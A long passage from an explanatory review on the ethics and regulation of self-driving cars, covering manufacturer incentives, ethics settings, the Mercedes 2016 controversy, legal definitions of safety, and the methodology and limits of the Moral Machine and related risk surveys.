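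The same incentive exists in everyday driving. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that manufacturers have reason to program cars to favour their own passengers over weaker road users. A car that passed close to a cyclist to keep well away from oncoming traffic would suit its buyer, but the cyclist would have no say in which car the buyer chose.

The surveys may not predict how buyers will behave. Bonnefon and colleagues said the gap between the two purchase ratings reflected public feeling at the very start of a new issue and might not last. The participants spent no money, did not necessarily represent the American public, and knew for certain who would die. The conflict appears to fade when surveys ask about small risks rather than certain deaths. Waymo also sells rides rather than cars, so its customers don't choose the software. They could switch to a rival that promised to put passengers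 first, but that rival would have to make the promise publicly.

### One setting for everyone or one for each owner

There are two opposing proposals for solving the social dilemma. Gogoll and Müller (2017) defended one of them, a mandatory ethics setting, under which every car in a society would handle crash dilemmas in the same way. They argued that personal settings would most likely lead to a prisoner's dilemma, so a mandatory setting would be in people's own interest even though they might be sacrificed.

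*Moral Decision Making* notes that speed limits restrict each driver's freedom but make the wider community safer, and suggests that policymakers might choose cars that protect the greatest number for similar reasons. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a speed limit also protects the driver who obeys it and never requires that driver to die for somebody else. Making a setting mandatory also doesn't resolve the disagreement about what it should be, because someone still has to choose it.

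Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed an "ethical knob" that would let the user choose how the car weighs its passengers against other people. At one end the car would put other people first, at the other its passengers, and in the middle it would treat everyone equally. The manufacturer would no longer have to make the choice, and people with different moral values could each have a car that suited them.

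If the table is right, most people would set the knob to favour themselves, and pedestrians and cyclists, who have no knob, would bear the result. The philosopher Lin (2014) opposed adjustable settings in *Here's a Terrible Idea*. Bonnefon and colleagues left open whether a buyer who knowingly picked a setting is to blame for the harm it does.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both proposals, each on deontological and utilitarian grounds, and concludes that cars should have no ethics settings. This would spare governments and owners an unpleasant decision about crashes. But somebody would still be making a moral choice, because the car would need weights for risk and delay when it came up behind the cyclist.

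For now, the argument for a mandatory setting is stronger, but a personal setting is probably easier to sell. A government could combine them by fixing a minimum level of protection for people outside the car and letting owners choose only among settings that meet it. An owner could then accept more delay to give cyclists extra room, but could not save time by giving them less than the minimum.

### Why manufacturers avoid stating priorities

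Mercedes-Benz drew press attention in 2016 when it appeared to choose whom its self-driving cars would save. According to Motor Authority's *Mercedes denies claims its self-driving cars will prioritize own occupants*, the magazine Car and Driver reported on 7 October that the company's future cars would always put their occupants first. The report quoted Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes safety manager, from an interview at the Paris motor show. He said that if a car could be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". A week later, in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, Morris (2016) wrote in Fortune that the cars would do this even if pedestrians had to die.

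The company soon backed away from that position. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed the full statement from Daimler, which owned Mercedes-Benz. Daimler said neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that the company had never decided in favour of occupants. It added that choosing one person over another was illegal in Germany, and that the quotation was incorrect.

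A company spokesman told Jalopnik that Car and Driver had left out some of von Hugo's words. Auto Express printed almost the same words in *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians*, also from an interview at the Paris show. The quotation was therefore probably not invented, though both magazines could have left out the same context. Von Hugo had also told Car and Driver that 99 per cent of the engineering work went into preventing such situations.

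Jalopnik explained that neither answer would have helped Mercedes. If the company protects the car's occupants, people picture an expensive car running down someone who could never afford one. If it protects pedestrians, it tells customers that their own car may kill them. The psychologist Joshua Greene, quoted in Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?*, concluded that manufacturers have "little incentive to publicize their operating principles".

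Daimler's statement also called for a "broad international discourse" and promised to follow the law and whatever society found acceptable. But legislators and the public can't easily discuss how a car should distribute risk if manufacturers don't tell them how their cars do this now.

Companies more often reply that crash dilemmas don't happen. The blog Freewheeling quotes the Google engineer Andrew Chatham, who said that the company's cars had never had to choose between a baby stroller and a grandmother. In response, it cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a crash dilemma arose only once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. That rate is only an illustration, but if it were right, Waymo's 220 million miles would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including even one dilemma, so a clean record would prove little.

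The blog's author also recalls a less dramatic case, in which his father was driving on an icy road in the north-east of England and had to choose between braking hard, which might have caused a skid, and running over a rabbit. He ran over the rabbit. Hardly anyone would object, but a manufacturer has to decide what the car should do if the animal is a dog, or if the shape in the road might be a child.

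A motive for silence doesn't prove that companies are hiding something. Chatham may have thought the problem unimportant, and one embarrassing interview is weak evidence about a whole industry. The company documents that Martinho and colleagues reviewed contain no trolley-style dilemmas, which is better evidence that companies are generally silent about them. Companies can also state some priorities without saying who would be harmed. For example, a promise to brake is much easier to defend than a promise to save the passenger.

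### Agreeing that cars should be "safe"

People can also appear to agree on a rule because they understand its words differently. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, say that "safety" and "risk" have no precise meaning in everyday language, so everyone can support "safe" cars while expecting different things from them.

Engineers usually define safety as freedom from unreasonable risk. Under this relative notion, a car can be safe and still have a small chance of hurting someone. The public and some lawyers may lean towards an absolute notion, in which safe means out of danger altogether. The absolute notion rules out overtaking the cyclist, since every pass carries some risk. The relative notion permits a pass when the risk is low enough, but doesn't specify how low.

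Nolte and colleagues found both notions in the German regulation that implements the country's law on self-driving cars. One clause forbids the cars to "endanger the life and limb of persons", and another withdraws a permit if such hazards "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, these clauses would ban every self-driving car. Other passages accept the ordinary risk of local traffic or require the cars to be safer than human-driven ones. An engineer therefore can't tell from the text whether a car has to be perfect, as good as a human driver, or better than one.

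The rules also differ in what they treat as harm. The European Union's regulation mainly addresses injury to people. In the British Act, Nolte and colleagues identify three kinds of harm: injury, breaches of traffic law and inconvenience to the public. If inconvenience counts as harm, the Waymo cars that blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut caused harm, although they injured nobody.

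Better definitions, which Nolte and colleagues recommend, would remove some of this confusion. They also want developers to record their reasons whenever they trade one value against another, such as safety against mobility. For example, a car that never overtakes a cyclist, rather than squeezing past, gives up mobility for safety. A definition can make that trade visible, but people who fully understand it may still disagree about how much delay is acceptable.

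### Laws written for people, cars that need numbers

Even a clear legal rule has to be turned into numbers before a car can follow it. Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair examined this step in a paper for *Philosophy & Technology*, summarised by the Swedish research centre SAFER in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* (2025). They asked what German and European law required a self-driving car to do in three traffic scenarios with conflicting ethical, legal and practical claims.

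The paper concludes that the law gives a self-driving car no meaningful guidance or limit. People can interpret its abstract language on the spot, but software needs exact instructions. The car also sees its surroundings imperfectly and can only estimate what other people will do. Somebody has to decide, for instance, how sure the car must be that the lane is clear before it moves out around a cyclist. If regulators don't decide, manufacturers must, and the paper argues that private companies shouldn't make ethical decisions that affect public safety so heavily.

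Some rules are more exact than this criticism suggests. Nolte and colleagues mention a German requirement that a car at a junction keep a time to collision of more than three seconds. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed. A programmer can use the three-second limit directly, although a manufacturer may depart from it after a systematic safety evaluation.

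Another example is United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane but can ask a human to take over. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, sets out its three conditions for swerving to avoid a crash:

- Swerving must be at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users.
- It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
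- It must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

Hölzer argues that a car facing a crash should normally brake, given these conditions and the uncertain outcome of any swerve. Braking adds fewer unpredictable dangers than steering into another lane or off the road, and it doesn't require the car to compare lives. The proposal would suit a manufacturer that wants to avoid another interview like von Hugo's, and Hölzer works on driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral researcher and gives the views as his own.

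The case for braking is strong in an emergency, when the car has little time and poor information, but much weaker in ordinary traffic. Staying behind the cyclist for three miles is safe for the rider but delays everyone else, and the regulation's word "unmanageably" still needs a numerical threshold.

Exact rules can also fail to account for the limits of a car's sensors. Hölzer points out that present systems can't reliably recognise a person's age or sex, or always count the people in a group, so rules about such features may have little effect. But small people are harder to detect, which can put children at a disadvantage even if no programmer intended it. A ban on treating people differently by age would therefore not be enough, and regulators would also have to decide how much worse a car may be at detecting a child than an adult.

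Engineers have tried to build the law into the software more directly. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) review methods ranging from formal logic to computer programs for legal reasoning. They find serious difficulties where legal compliance depends on reliable perception. A program can represent "do not cross a solid line" quite easily, but the car must still recognise a worn line on a wet road.

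More exact law also has drawbacks. Every number would need evidence, and a badly chosen one could force cars to drive less well than their engineers could make them drive. Kirchmair partly accepts this objection. In a book with the philosopher Norbert Paulo, reviewed by Hölzer, he argues that regulation should limit companies' self-interest but leave room for good technical solutions. A regulator could do both by setting the required result, such as a limit on the extra risk a car may impose on a cyclist when passing, and letting the manufacturer choose the method.

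### One car in several countries

A manufacturer would like to sell the same car everywhere, but the law varies even within one country. According to Nolte and colleagues, Germany's own permits apply only on German roads, while the European Union's type approval for the same kind of car relies on a more consistent notion of safety. A company might have to explain the safety of the same car in two different ways, even for use in the same town.

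According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the European Union's data-protection law covers the data that self-driving cars collect, and its AI Act contains principles relevant to approving these cars. Lawmakers are still drawing up more specific approval rules for vehicles that use AI.

Moral differences between countries could make this harder. Hölzer asks whether manufacturers would have to develop national versions of their software if moral judgements vary between cultures. This needn't be a great obstacle for everyday driving, because a car can use a different passing distance in each country, just as it must obey different speed limits. Testing is the larger burden, because the manufacturer has to show that the car is safe with each set of values.

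Some legal differences may also matter less than they seem. German law puts human life first, while UN Regulation No. 157 lists conditions for swerving. Hölzer argues that both are meant to minimise harm and permit a swerve only when the car can predict the results well enough. If so, one cautious program could satisfy both.

The global regulations of June 2026 should reduce the differences further. Autonomous Vehicle International welcomed them as a way to prevent fragmented national approaches. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* describes them as performance-based, meaning they set the results a system must achieve. Countries that disagree about how a car should treat a cyclist can support such rules more easily than rules that prescribe a passing distance.

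### Whether disagreement really blocks rules

Germany, the European Union, Britain and the United Nations forum have all adopted some rules for self-driving cars since 2021, so moral disagreement has not blocked such rules.

Comenius Blog's *A Global Legal Framework for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the global rules took about ten years of technological progress and preparation, plus two years of formal drafting. But the technology developed more slowly than its supporters had predicted, so regulators had less reason to hurry. The dates alone don't show how much of the delay was due to ethics.

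Disagreement has more clearly affected what the laws contain. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) describes the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas in the German Act of 2021, which leaves out the ethics commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another. Britain's draft principles likewise leave open what counts as a disproportionate increase in risk.

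Vague wording lets people with different values accept the same law, and it lets legislators add detail once they have more experience. Germany, for example, will keep evaluating its rules until 2030. Sunstein's defence of incomplete agreement concerns judges who agree about a case and leave the theory open. It doesn't quite fit the laws on self-driving cars, because these use general words that most people accept and leave many cases open.

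The law can leave cases open for human drivers because each driver decides on the spot and a court can judge the decision afterwards. A manufacturer makes the choice in advance for every car that runs the software. If a court later rejects that choice, those cars may already have passed thousands of cyclists in the way the court rejected.

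## Surveys that make people choose who is spared

A regulator could avoid some of these surprises by finding out in advance which choices people accept. *How does the method change what we measure?* reports that researchers have mostly studied this with crash dilemmas, typically by asking people to make a series of choices between two outcomes. These surveys are choice experiments, in which the features of the options vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature affects people's choices without asking for their reasons.

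The largest of these surveys is the Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues opened in June 2016. By the time they published their results, more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. So many answers let the researchers measure average preferences very precisely, but an average can hide a lot of disagreement.

### What users saw

Each user saw two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had suddenly failed. The car stayed on course in one picture and swerved in the other, and each picture showed who would die. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the man, woman and boy in the car. The question was "What should the self-driving car do?", and users answered by clicking on a picture.

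Awad and colleagues varied nine factors. Six concerned the characters at risk: whether they were humans or pets, and their number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three concerned the situation: whether the car stayed on course or swerved, whether the characters were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five members, drawn from twenty characters that included a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, doctors, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat, but no cyclists.

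Each session had 13 crashes. Two tested each of the six character factors, and one was entirely random. A computer also randomised the three situational factors in every crash. This gave about 26 million possible crashes, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice. Users could stop early or play again, and the average user judged about 17 crashes.

At the end of a session, 492,921 people answered an optional survey about their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. No question identified engineers, regulators or professional drivers, so the data can't show whether these groups agree with one another or with the public.

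### How to read an AMCE

The main result for each factor is an average marginal component effect, or AMCE, a measure that the political scientists Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). It is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one of its features changes. For age, the formula is:

AMCE = E[Y(young, r; s) − Y(old, r; s)]

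Here r stands for the first group's other features and s for the group on the other side. Y is 1 if a person spares the first group and 0 if not. E is the average over all people and all values of r and s, in the proportions the survey uses.

Nobody judges the same crash with the same group both young and old, so researchers compare different crashes. If the computer assigns ages at random, the young and old groups will be alike on average in every other way, and the estimate is a simple subtraction:

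AMCE ≈ share of young groups that people spared − share of old groups that people spared

Awad and colleagues found an AMCE of 0.49 for age, which means that people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a group of younger characters than a group of older ones, averaged over everything else in the crash. Every crash that tested age set a younger group against an older one, so the two shares add up to 100 per cent. People therefore spared the younger group in roughly 75 per cent of decisions and the older group in 25 per cent. The AMCE for staying on course was 0.06, so people chose to keep the car on course in about 53 per cent of decisions and to swerve in 47 per cent.

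These are shares of decisions, so they don't show how much people agree with each other. An AMCE of 0.49 could arise if three-quarters of users always spared the young and the rest always spared the old, or if every user's choice depended on the other details and favoured the young three times out of four.

### The strongest preferences and the German rules

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also had weaker preferences for sparing pedestrians crossing legally, characters of higher status, fit characters and women. The weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

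Awad and colleagues also compared individual characters with an ordinary adult. People were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult man or woman, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. The criminal ranked below the dog, despite the overall preference for humans. That ranking also conflicts with rule 7 of the German ethics commission, which puts human life before animals.

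On the whole, though, rule 7 matches the survey. The preference for sparing the young conflicts with rule 9, which bans weighing age. Awad and colleagues predicted a "strong backlash" the day a self-driving car sacrificed children, but they didn't conclude that governments should let cars favour children. They read rule 9 as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, a choice they expected the public to support strongly.

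The commission's ban on sacrificing people who have no part in creating a risk may be harder to apply abroad. Users in poorer countries and countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because these users saw rules broken more often.

### Differences between people and countries

Personal traits made little difference. When Awad and colleagues considered all six together, none changed any preference by as much as 0.1. Men were slightly less inclined than women to spare female characters, and more religious people were somewhat more inclined to spare humans over pets. No trait reversed a preference. For example, men and women both spared women more often, and conservatives and progressives both favoured the young.

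This is some evidence of agreement, since a rule that appealed only to the young or the religious would be hard to defend. But it compares the averages of large groups, and men and women could have the same average even if each group were deeply divided.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and sorted them by how similar their nine AMCEs were. Three clusters emerged:

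- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains East Asian countries such as Japan, along with Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and an unusually strong one for sparing women. The clusters agreed most closely on sparing pedestrians over passengers and people who cross legally over those who don't. The agreement on pedestrians is poor evidence of a shared moral judgement, because the preference was weak everywhere. A weak average can mean that most people hardly care, or that strong opinions on both sides cancel out.

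*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reproduces scores for four countries from the Moral Machine's website. The scores rank 117 countries from 0, for the country with the weakest preference, to 1, for the country with the strongest.

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
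| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that Japanese users had the weakest preference of any ranked country for saving more people, not that they had no such preference. Two countries can be far apart on this scale and still both prefer to save more people.

The differences between countries follow known cultural patterns. Awad and colleagues compared 72 countries with the United States, using an existing measure of cultural distance based on a worldwide survey of values. Countries culturally further from the United States tended to differ more from it in their Moral Machine answers, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Users in individualistic countries more strongly preferred saving more people and saving the young. Users in countries with greater economic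 inequality favoured high-status characters more, with a correlation of 0.41.

Random clicking would not produce such patterns, so they suggest that the survey measured something real. They also make a worldwide rule about age look less promising. Some national figures are based on few people, as the number of respondents per country in the analysis ranged from 101 to 448,125.

### Who answered

The users chose to visit the website, and many were probably already interested in self-driving cars. About 70 per cent were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The sample is so large that random error is negligible (the standard error for age is 0.0008), but its size doesn't correct for the ways users may differ from people who didn't take part.

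Awad and colleagues tested how much their results for the United States changed when they weighted respondents to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The preference for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably, but the other results hardly changed. This method assumes that people who play the Moral Machine make the same judgements as others of the same age, gender, income and education, which may not be true. The researchers did not repeat the test for other countries.

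The worldwide averages also depend on how many people took part in each country. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France had more participants than most. The researchers considered giving every country the same weight, but Luxembourg would then count as much as India. Weighting by population would give India and China a very large influence. They kept the sample as it was and acknowledged that each choice could be criticized.

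*Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) provides better evidence, from samples that roughly matched the American and British populations. The samples included 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons, after excluding people who failed attention checks. About half of them had to choose which of two groups a car should kill, with separate questions about age, gender and other characteristics. Their answers closely matched the worldwide pattern in the Moral Machine, so self-selection probably doesn't explain the Moral Machine's main results, at least in these two countries.

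### Letting people choose equal treatment

Bigman and Gray objected instead that asking whether a car should kill men or women assumes that it should treat them unequally. People who think gender shouldn't matter have no way to say so. The researchers therefore gave the other half of their participants a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

People answered very differently when surveys let them choose equal treatment. When they had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, but 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80 per cent wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

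In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of the options. The first two used the word "kill", but the third referred only to treating lives equally. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy, but fewer people would choose it.

Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the personal feature in question. Large majorities still chose it: 92.6 per cent for gender, 88.8 per cent for fitness and 84.7 per cent for status. But 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. Awad and colleagues calculated that the new wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points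 on half the questions. The wording clearly affected the answers, but not enough to account for majorities of that size.

In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk, and the other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. Most (89.9 per cent) chose the first car. This is limited evidence about age, because anyone who wanted cars to spare children had to accept a car that also favoured the rich.

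Awad and colleagues also analysed unpublished data from 585,531 users. After a session, users could set a slider for each of the nine factors to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians against passengers, but not for age, species, number of lives or legal crossing. The sliders clearly contradicted users' choices in the crashes only on status. Users had favoured high-status characters in the crashes but mostly put the status slider in the middle.

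The sliders may also have drawn answers towards users' earlier choices, because the website had estimated each slider's starting position from those choices. The researchers therefore looked separately at people who had moved a given slider, and found the same pattern. But these people were still self-selected, and they had just judged a series of crashes in which somebody always had to die.

The two groups of researchers agree that few people, when given the option to say so, want a car to consider gender or status. But they disagree about age. The Moral Machine's slider results suggest that the public would resist the German ban on weighing age, while Bigman and Gray's results suggest that most people already support it. A government that relied on either result alone could seriously misjudge public opinion.

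"Treat equally" also doesn't settle what the car should do, because it must still hit somebody. It could count the people on each side, stay on course or choose at random. The most popular car in Bigman and Gray's third study takes the number of people into account. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), an experiment on group discussion, adds the same option to a car dilemma, but there equal treatment means choosing at random. People who agree on equal treatment may therefore still disagree about what the car should do.

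### Other answers that the survey left out

People might also prefer answers other than equal treatment. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 dilemmas with two options and added a compromise and a course of action that changed the terms of the conflict. Five people judged each dilemma, and they chose one of the added options about 60 per cent of the time.

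The dilemmas came from film plots and from situations that AI systems might face, so the figure may not apply to crashes. In the film dilemmas about safety and security, people rarely chose the added options. Offering only two options may therefore distort answers less in a real crash dilemma, where the car has no alternatives. It would distort them seriously in questions about everyday driving. For example, a survey that asked only whether a car should squeeze past a cyclist or swerve towards oncoming traffic would leave out the obvious answer of slowing down and waiting.

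Some people may not want the car to decide at all. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, in which people preferred to leave the decision to a human driver rather than to AI. That option doesn't exist in a car without a driver, but the preference is a reason not to treat a click on one of two pictures as approval of either.

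People's choices also depend on how long they have to answer. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) describe seven studies in the United States and Denmark that used pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. In the first, a car had to kill either one pedestrian or its one passenger. Of the people given five seconds to answer, 21.5 per cent sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 per cent of those given 30 seconds.

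The researchers also asked some participants to imagine being the passenger and others to imagine being the pedestrian. The imagined passengers sacrificed the pedestrian in 32.4 per cent of cases and the imagined pedestrians in 22.8 per cent. People leaned towards saving themselves, but most of the imagined passengers still spared the pedestrian. The researchers removed about a quarter of the participants for answering too slowly or too quickly for their condition, and these exclusions could have affected the comparison.

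The slower answer seems more suitable for a regulator to use, since engineers and legislators have months to think about a rule. An average over millions of clicks mixes quick reactions with careful judgements.

In the Moral Machine, the car could also identify everyone exactly, and anyone it hit was certain to die. Awad and colleagues called these assumptions technologically unrealistic but needed them to keep the survey manageable. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* reports experiments in which people became more willing to save pedestrians as the pedestrians' risk of injury rose. People's choices when death is certain may therefore be a poor guide to their views on small risks, such as the risk to a cyclist when a car passes too close.

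### Why an AMCE is not a majority

The AMCE for a feature can be positive even when most people prefer the opposite, so a positive AMCE does not by itself show that most people prefer the feature.

Suppose five people take a survey in which each group is either young or old and is crossing either legally or illegally. A coin toss decides each feature for each group. Two people put age first and favour the young. The other three put lawfulness first, and favour the old only when the groups are tied on lawfulness.

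The people who put age first always spare a young group over an old one. A young group meets an old group half the time and another young group the other half, when it is spared in half of the crashes. They therefore spare young groups 75 per cent of the time and old groups 25 per cent, a difference of +0.5. For the people who put lawfulness first, age matters only in the half of crashes where the groups are tied on lawfulness. Their difference is half as large and in the other direction, −0.25.

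| People | What they put first | Whom they favour if all else is equal | Effect of youth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Age | The young | +0.5 each |
| Three | Lawfulness | The old | −0.25 each |

The AMCE is the average of the five:

(2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.25) / 5 = +0.05

The survey would show a slight preference for the young, although three of the five people favour the old. The two who favour the young have more influence on the average because they choose by age in every crash where the ages differ.

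Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) made this criticism of research on elections in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* The statistician Imai (2020) summarised one of their examples in *Discussion*, a conference talk. In it, three of five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party, but they care more about party than gender. The other two care most about electing a woman. The AMCE for men is −1/15, which appears to show that voters prefer women.

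Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022) accept the arithmetic but defend the AMCE in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*. They argue that the strength of a preference should count, because candidates differ in many ways at once. Most voters are right-handed and might slightly prefer a right-handed candidate, but this would hardly affect an election, so the AMCE for handedness would rightly be close to zero.

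This is a good defence for elections, where researchers usually want to know how a feature changes a candidate's share of the vote. For self-driving cars, the AMCE helps to predict how often people would side with the younger group across a varied set of crashes. But a legislator deciding whether to ban the use of age also needs to know how many people would support the ban, which the AMCE doesn't measure.

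Researchers can't easily recover the number from the same data either. Bansak and colleagues found that a choice experiment of typical size essentially can't be used to estimate what share of people prefer a feature, because each person gives too few answers. The Moral Machine has a huge number of users, but a session includes only two crashes designed to test age. The slider data are more useful because each user gave a separate answer about age.

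Researchers still use the averages to represent human opinion. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how close their nine AMCEs are to those of the Moral Machine's users. A model with a perfect score would match the average user, but it could disagree with most people on a particular crash. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the data to test ways of choosing a common policy and treats each country as a single voter, which leaves out disagreement within countries.

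### Whether the features were independent

The simple subtraction for estimating an AMCE works only if the computer randomises each feature independently of the others. Otherwise the estimate for one feature may include the effect of another that tends to appear with it. For example, if most of the young characters were crossing legally, a preference for lawfulness would look like a preference for youth.

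The Moral Machine only partly meets this condition. Passengers can't cross a road illegally, so a character's legal status depends on whether they are in the car. Awad and colleagues therefore compared passengers with pedestrians only where there were no signals, and legal with illegal crossing only between two groups of pedestrians. This removes the bias but narrows the results. The small preference for pedestrians over passengers, for example, was measured only at crossings without signals.

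The researchers also restricted the pairings, always setting young characters against older ones, women against men, and humans against pets. A fully random survey would sometimes set two young groups against each other, and age couldn't affect that choice. Awad and colleagues expected that including equal numbers of both kinds of crash would halve the AMCEs for age, gender, fitness, status and species. The AMCE for age would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25, even though people's preferences were the same. The AMCE for number of lives wouldn't change, so the gap between number and age would widen.

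Signals created another link. When both groups were on foot and the crossing had signals, one group always had a green light and the other a red one, so the groups were never tied on lawfulness. Of the five people in the example, the three who put lawfulness first would ignore age at crossings with signals, and the AMCE for youth would be +0.4. At crossings without signals, those three would always favour the old, and the AMCE would be −0.2. The overall AMCE would depend on how many crossings had signals, which the researchers decide.

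Awad and colleagues showed people crossings without signals more often than other crossings, then weighted the answers to compensate. Imai warns against giving every value of a feature equal weight without a reason, because real cases are rarely spread that evenly. The choice of weights doesn't matter if a feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. That seems unlikely here, since someone may want to protect a child more than an adult but care less about either if they run out against a red light.

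The design also provides little information about conflicts between the three strongest preferences. In crashes about age, both groups had the same number of people and the same mix of men and women. In crashes about number, the larger group contained the same characters as the smaller one, plus additional characters, so saving more lives never meant saving fewer children or fewer of any other kind of character. Only the one random crash in each session could make users choose between saving one child and saving two elderly people. People who agree on saving younger people and larger groups may disagree about that choice.

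## Surveys that ask people to share out risk

Crash dilemmas are a poor guide to ordinary driving if people judge small risks differently from certain deaths. Krügel and Matthias Uhl, two researchers in Germany, tested this with surveys that asked people to weigh the probability of a collision against its severity, which mostly meant the number of people it would kill. Most participants wanted a self-driving car to consider both, and the answers were very similar in eight countries.

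### Small risks in place of certain deaths

Krügel's dissertation reviews several objections to crash surveys. Davnall argued that braking is always the best response to an unavoidable crash, so a car never needs to choose a victim. Himmelreich pointed out that a car with enough control to choose could probably avoid the crash. Nyholm and Smids suspected that moral judgements about risk are entirely different in kind from judgements about known outcomes.

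*Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) reports three online studies with 1,011 people in the United States, each of whom judged a single case. The first study began with the standard tram case, in which 92 per cent thought the tram should kill one person instead of five. When the five had a 1 per cent chance of getting away, 91 per cent thought so.

The second study raised the five people's chance of escape to 20, 50 and then 80 per cent. The share who would sacrifice the one person fell gradually, reaching 49 per cent at the last step. At that step the expected number of deaths is one on either track, because five people each have a 20 per cent chance of dying (5 × 0.2 = 1). We would expect people who care only about expected deaths to split evenly here. Someone who cared only about making a deadly collision less likely would have sent the tram towards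 the five as soon as the five had any real chance of escape.

In the third study, an empty self-driving car approached a narrowing in the road, with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The car had a 1 per cent chance of hitting the lone worker if it kept to that side. Its chance of hitting the five was 1, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 per cent across versions. When the chances were equal, 90 per cent of people put the lone worker at risk. This share fell as the risk to the five fell, in almost the same way as in the tram cases. People apparently compared the two risks with each other and paid little attention to how small both were.

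These results count against Nyholm and Smids, at least where the choice concerns the number of people at risk. Each participant answered only one question, so the results don't show that each of them balanced probability against severity. But the share sparing the five fell gradually, so people probably differed in how much lower the risk to the five had to be before they would spare the one. If half the participants had counted only lives and the other half only probabilities, the share would have dropped to about half at the first step and stayed there.

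### Placing a car between two others

Krügel and Uhl then replaced the choice between two options with a slider. In a survey of 1,807 people in Germany, participants saw a picture of a self-driving car travelling between two other road users. They could move the car left or right in 99 steps to where they thought it should drive.

The overall chance of a collision was very small, and was lowest when the yellow car was in the middle. Each step towards a neighbour raised the chance of hitting that neighbour by more than the step before. Red bars under the picture showed the chance of hitting each neighbour. Any collision would kill everyone involved, so its severity depended only on how many people were in the vehicles.

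The researchers prepared 29 situations and assigned each participant one at random. In 24 of them, the yellow car had a car on each side, each carrying one to five people. In the other five, it had a cyclist on its right. Some participants imagined being passengers in the yellow car, while for the rest it was empty. The researchers also showed most situations in mirror image so that a habit of keeping to one side would not distort the results.

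The sample matched the German population by age, gender and federal state. Participants had to answer two questions about the task correctly before they could continue, so the results leave out people who found it confusing.

With one person in each neighbouring car, participants on average put the yellow car almost exactly in the middle. When one neighbouring car held more people than the other, they put the yellow car closer to the one with fewer people, and they generally moved it further in that direction as the difference grew. A car that only avoided collisions would have stayed in the middle every time.

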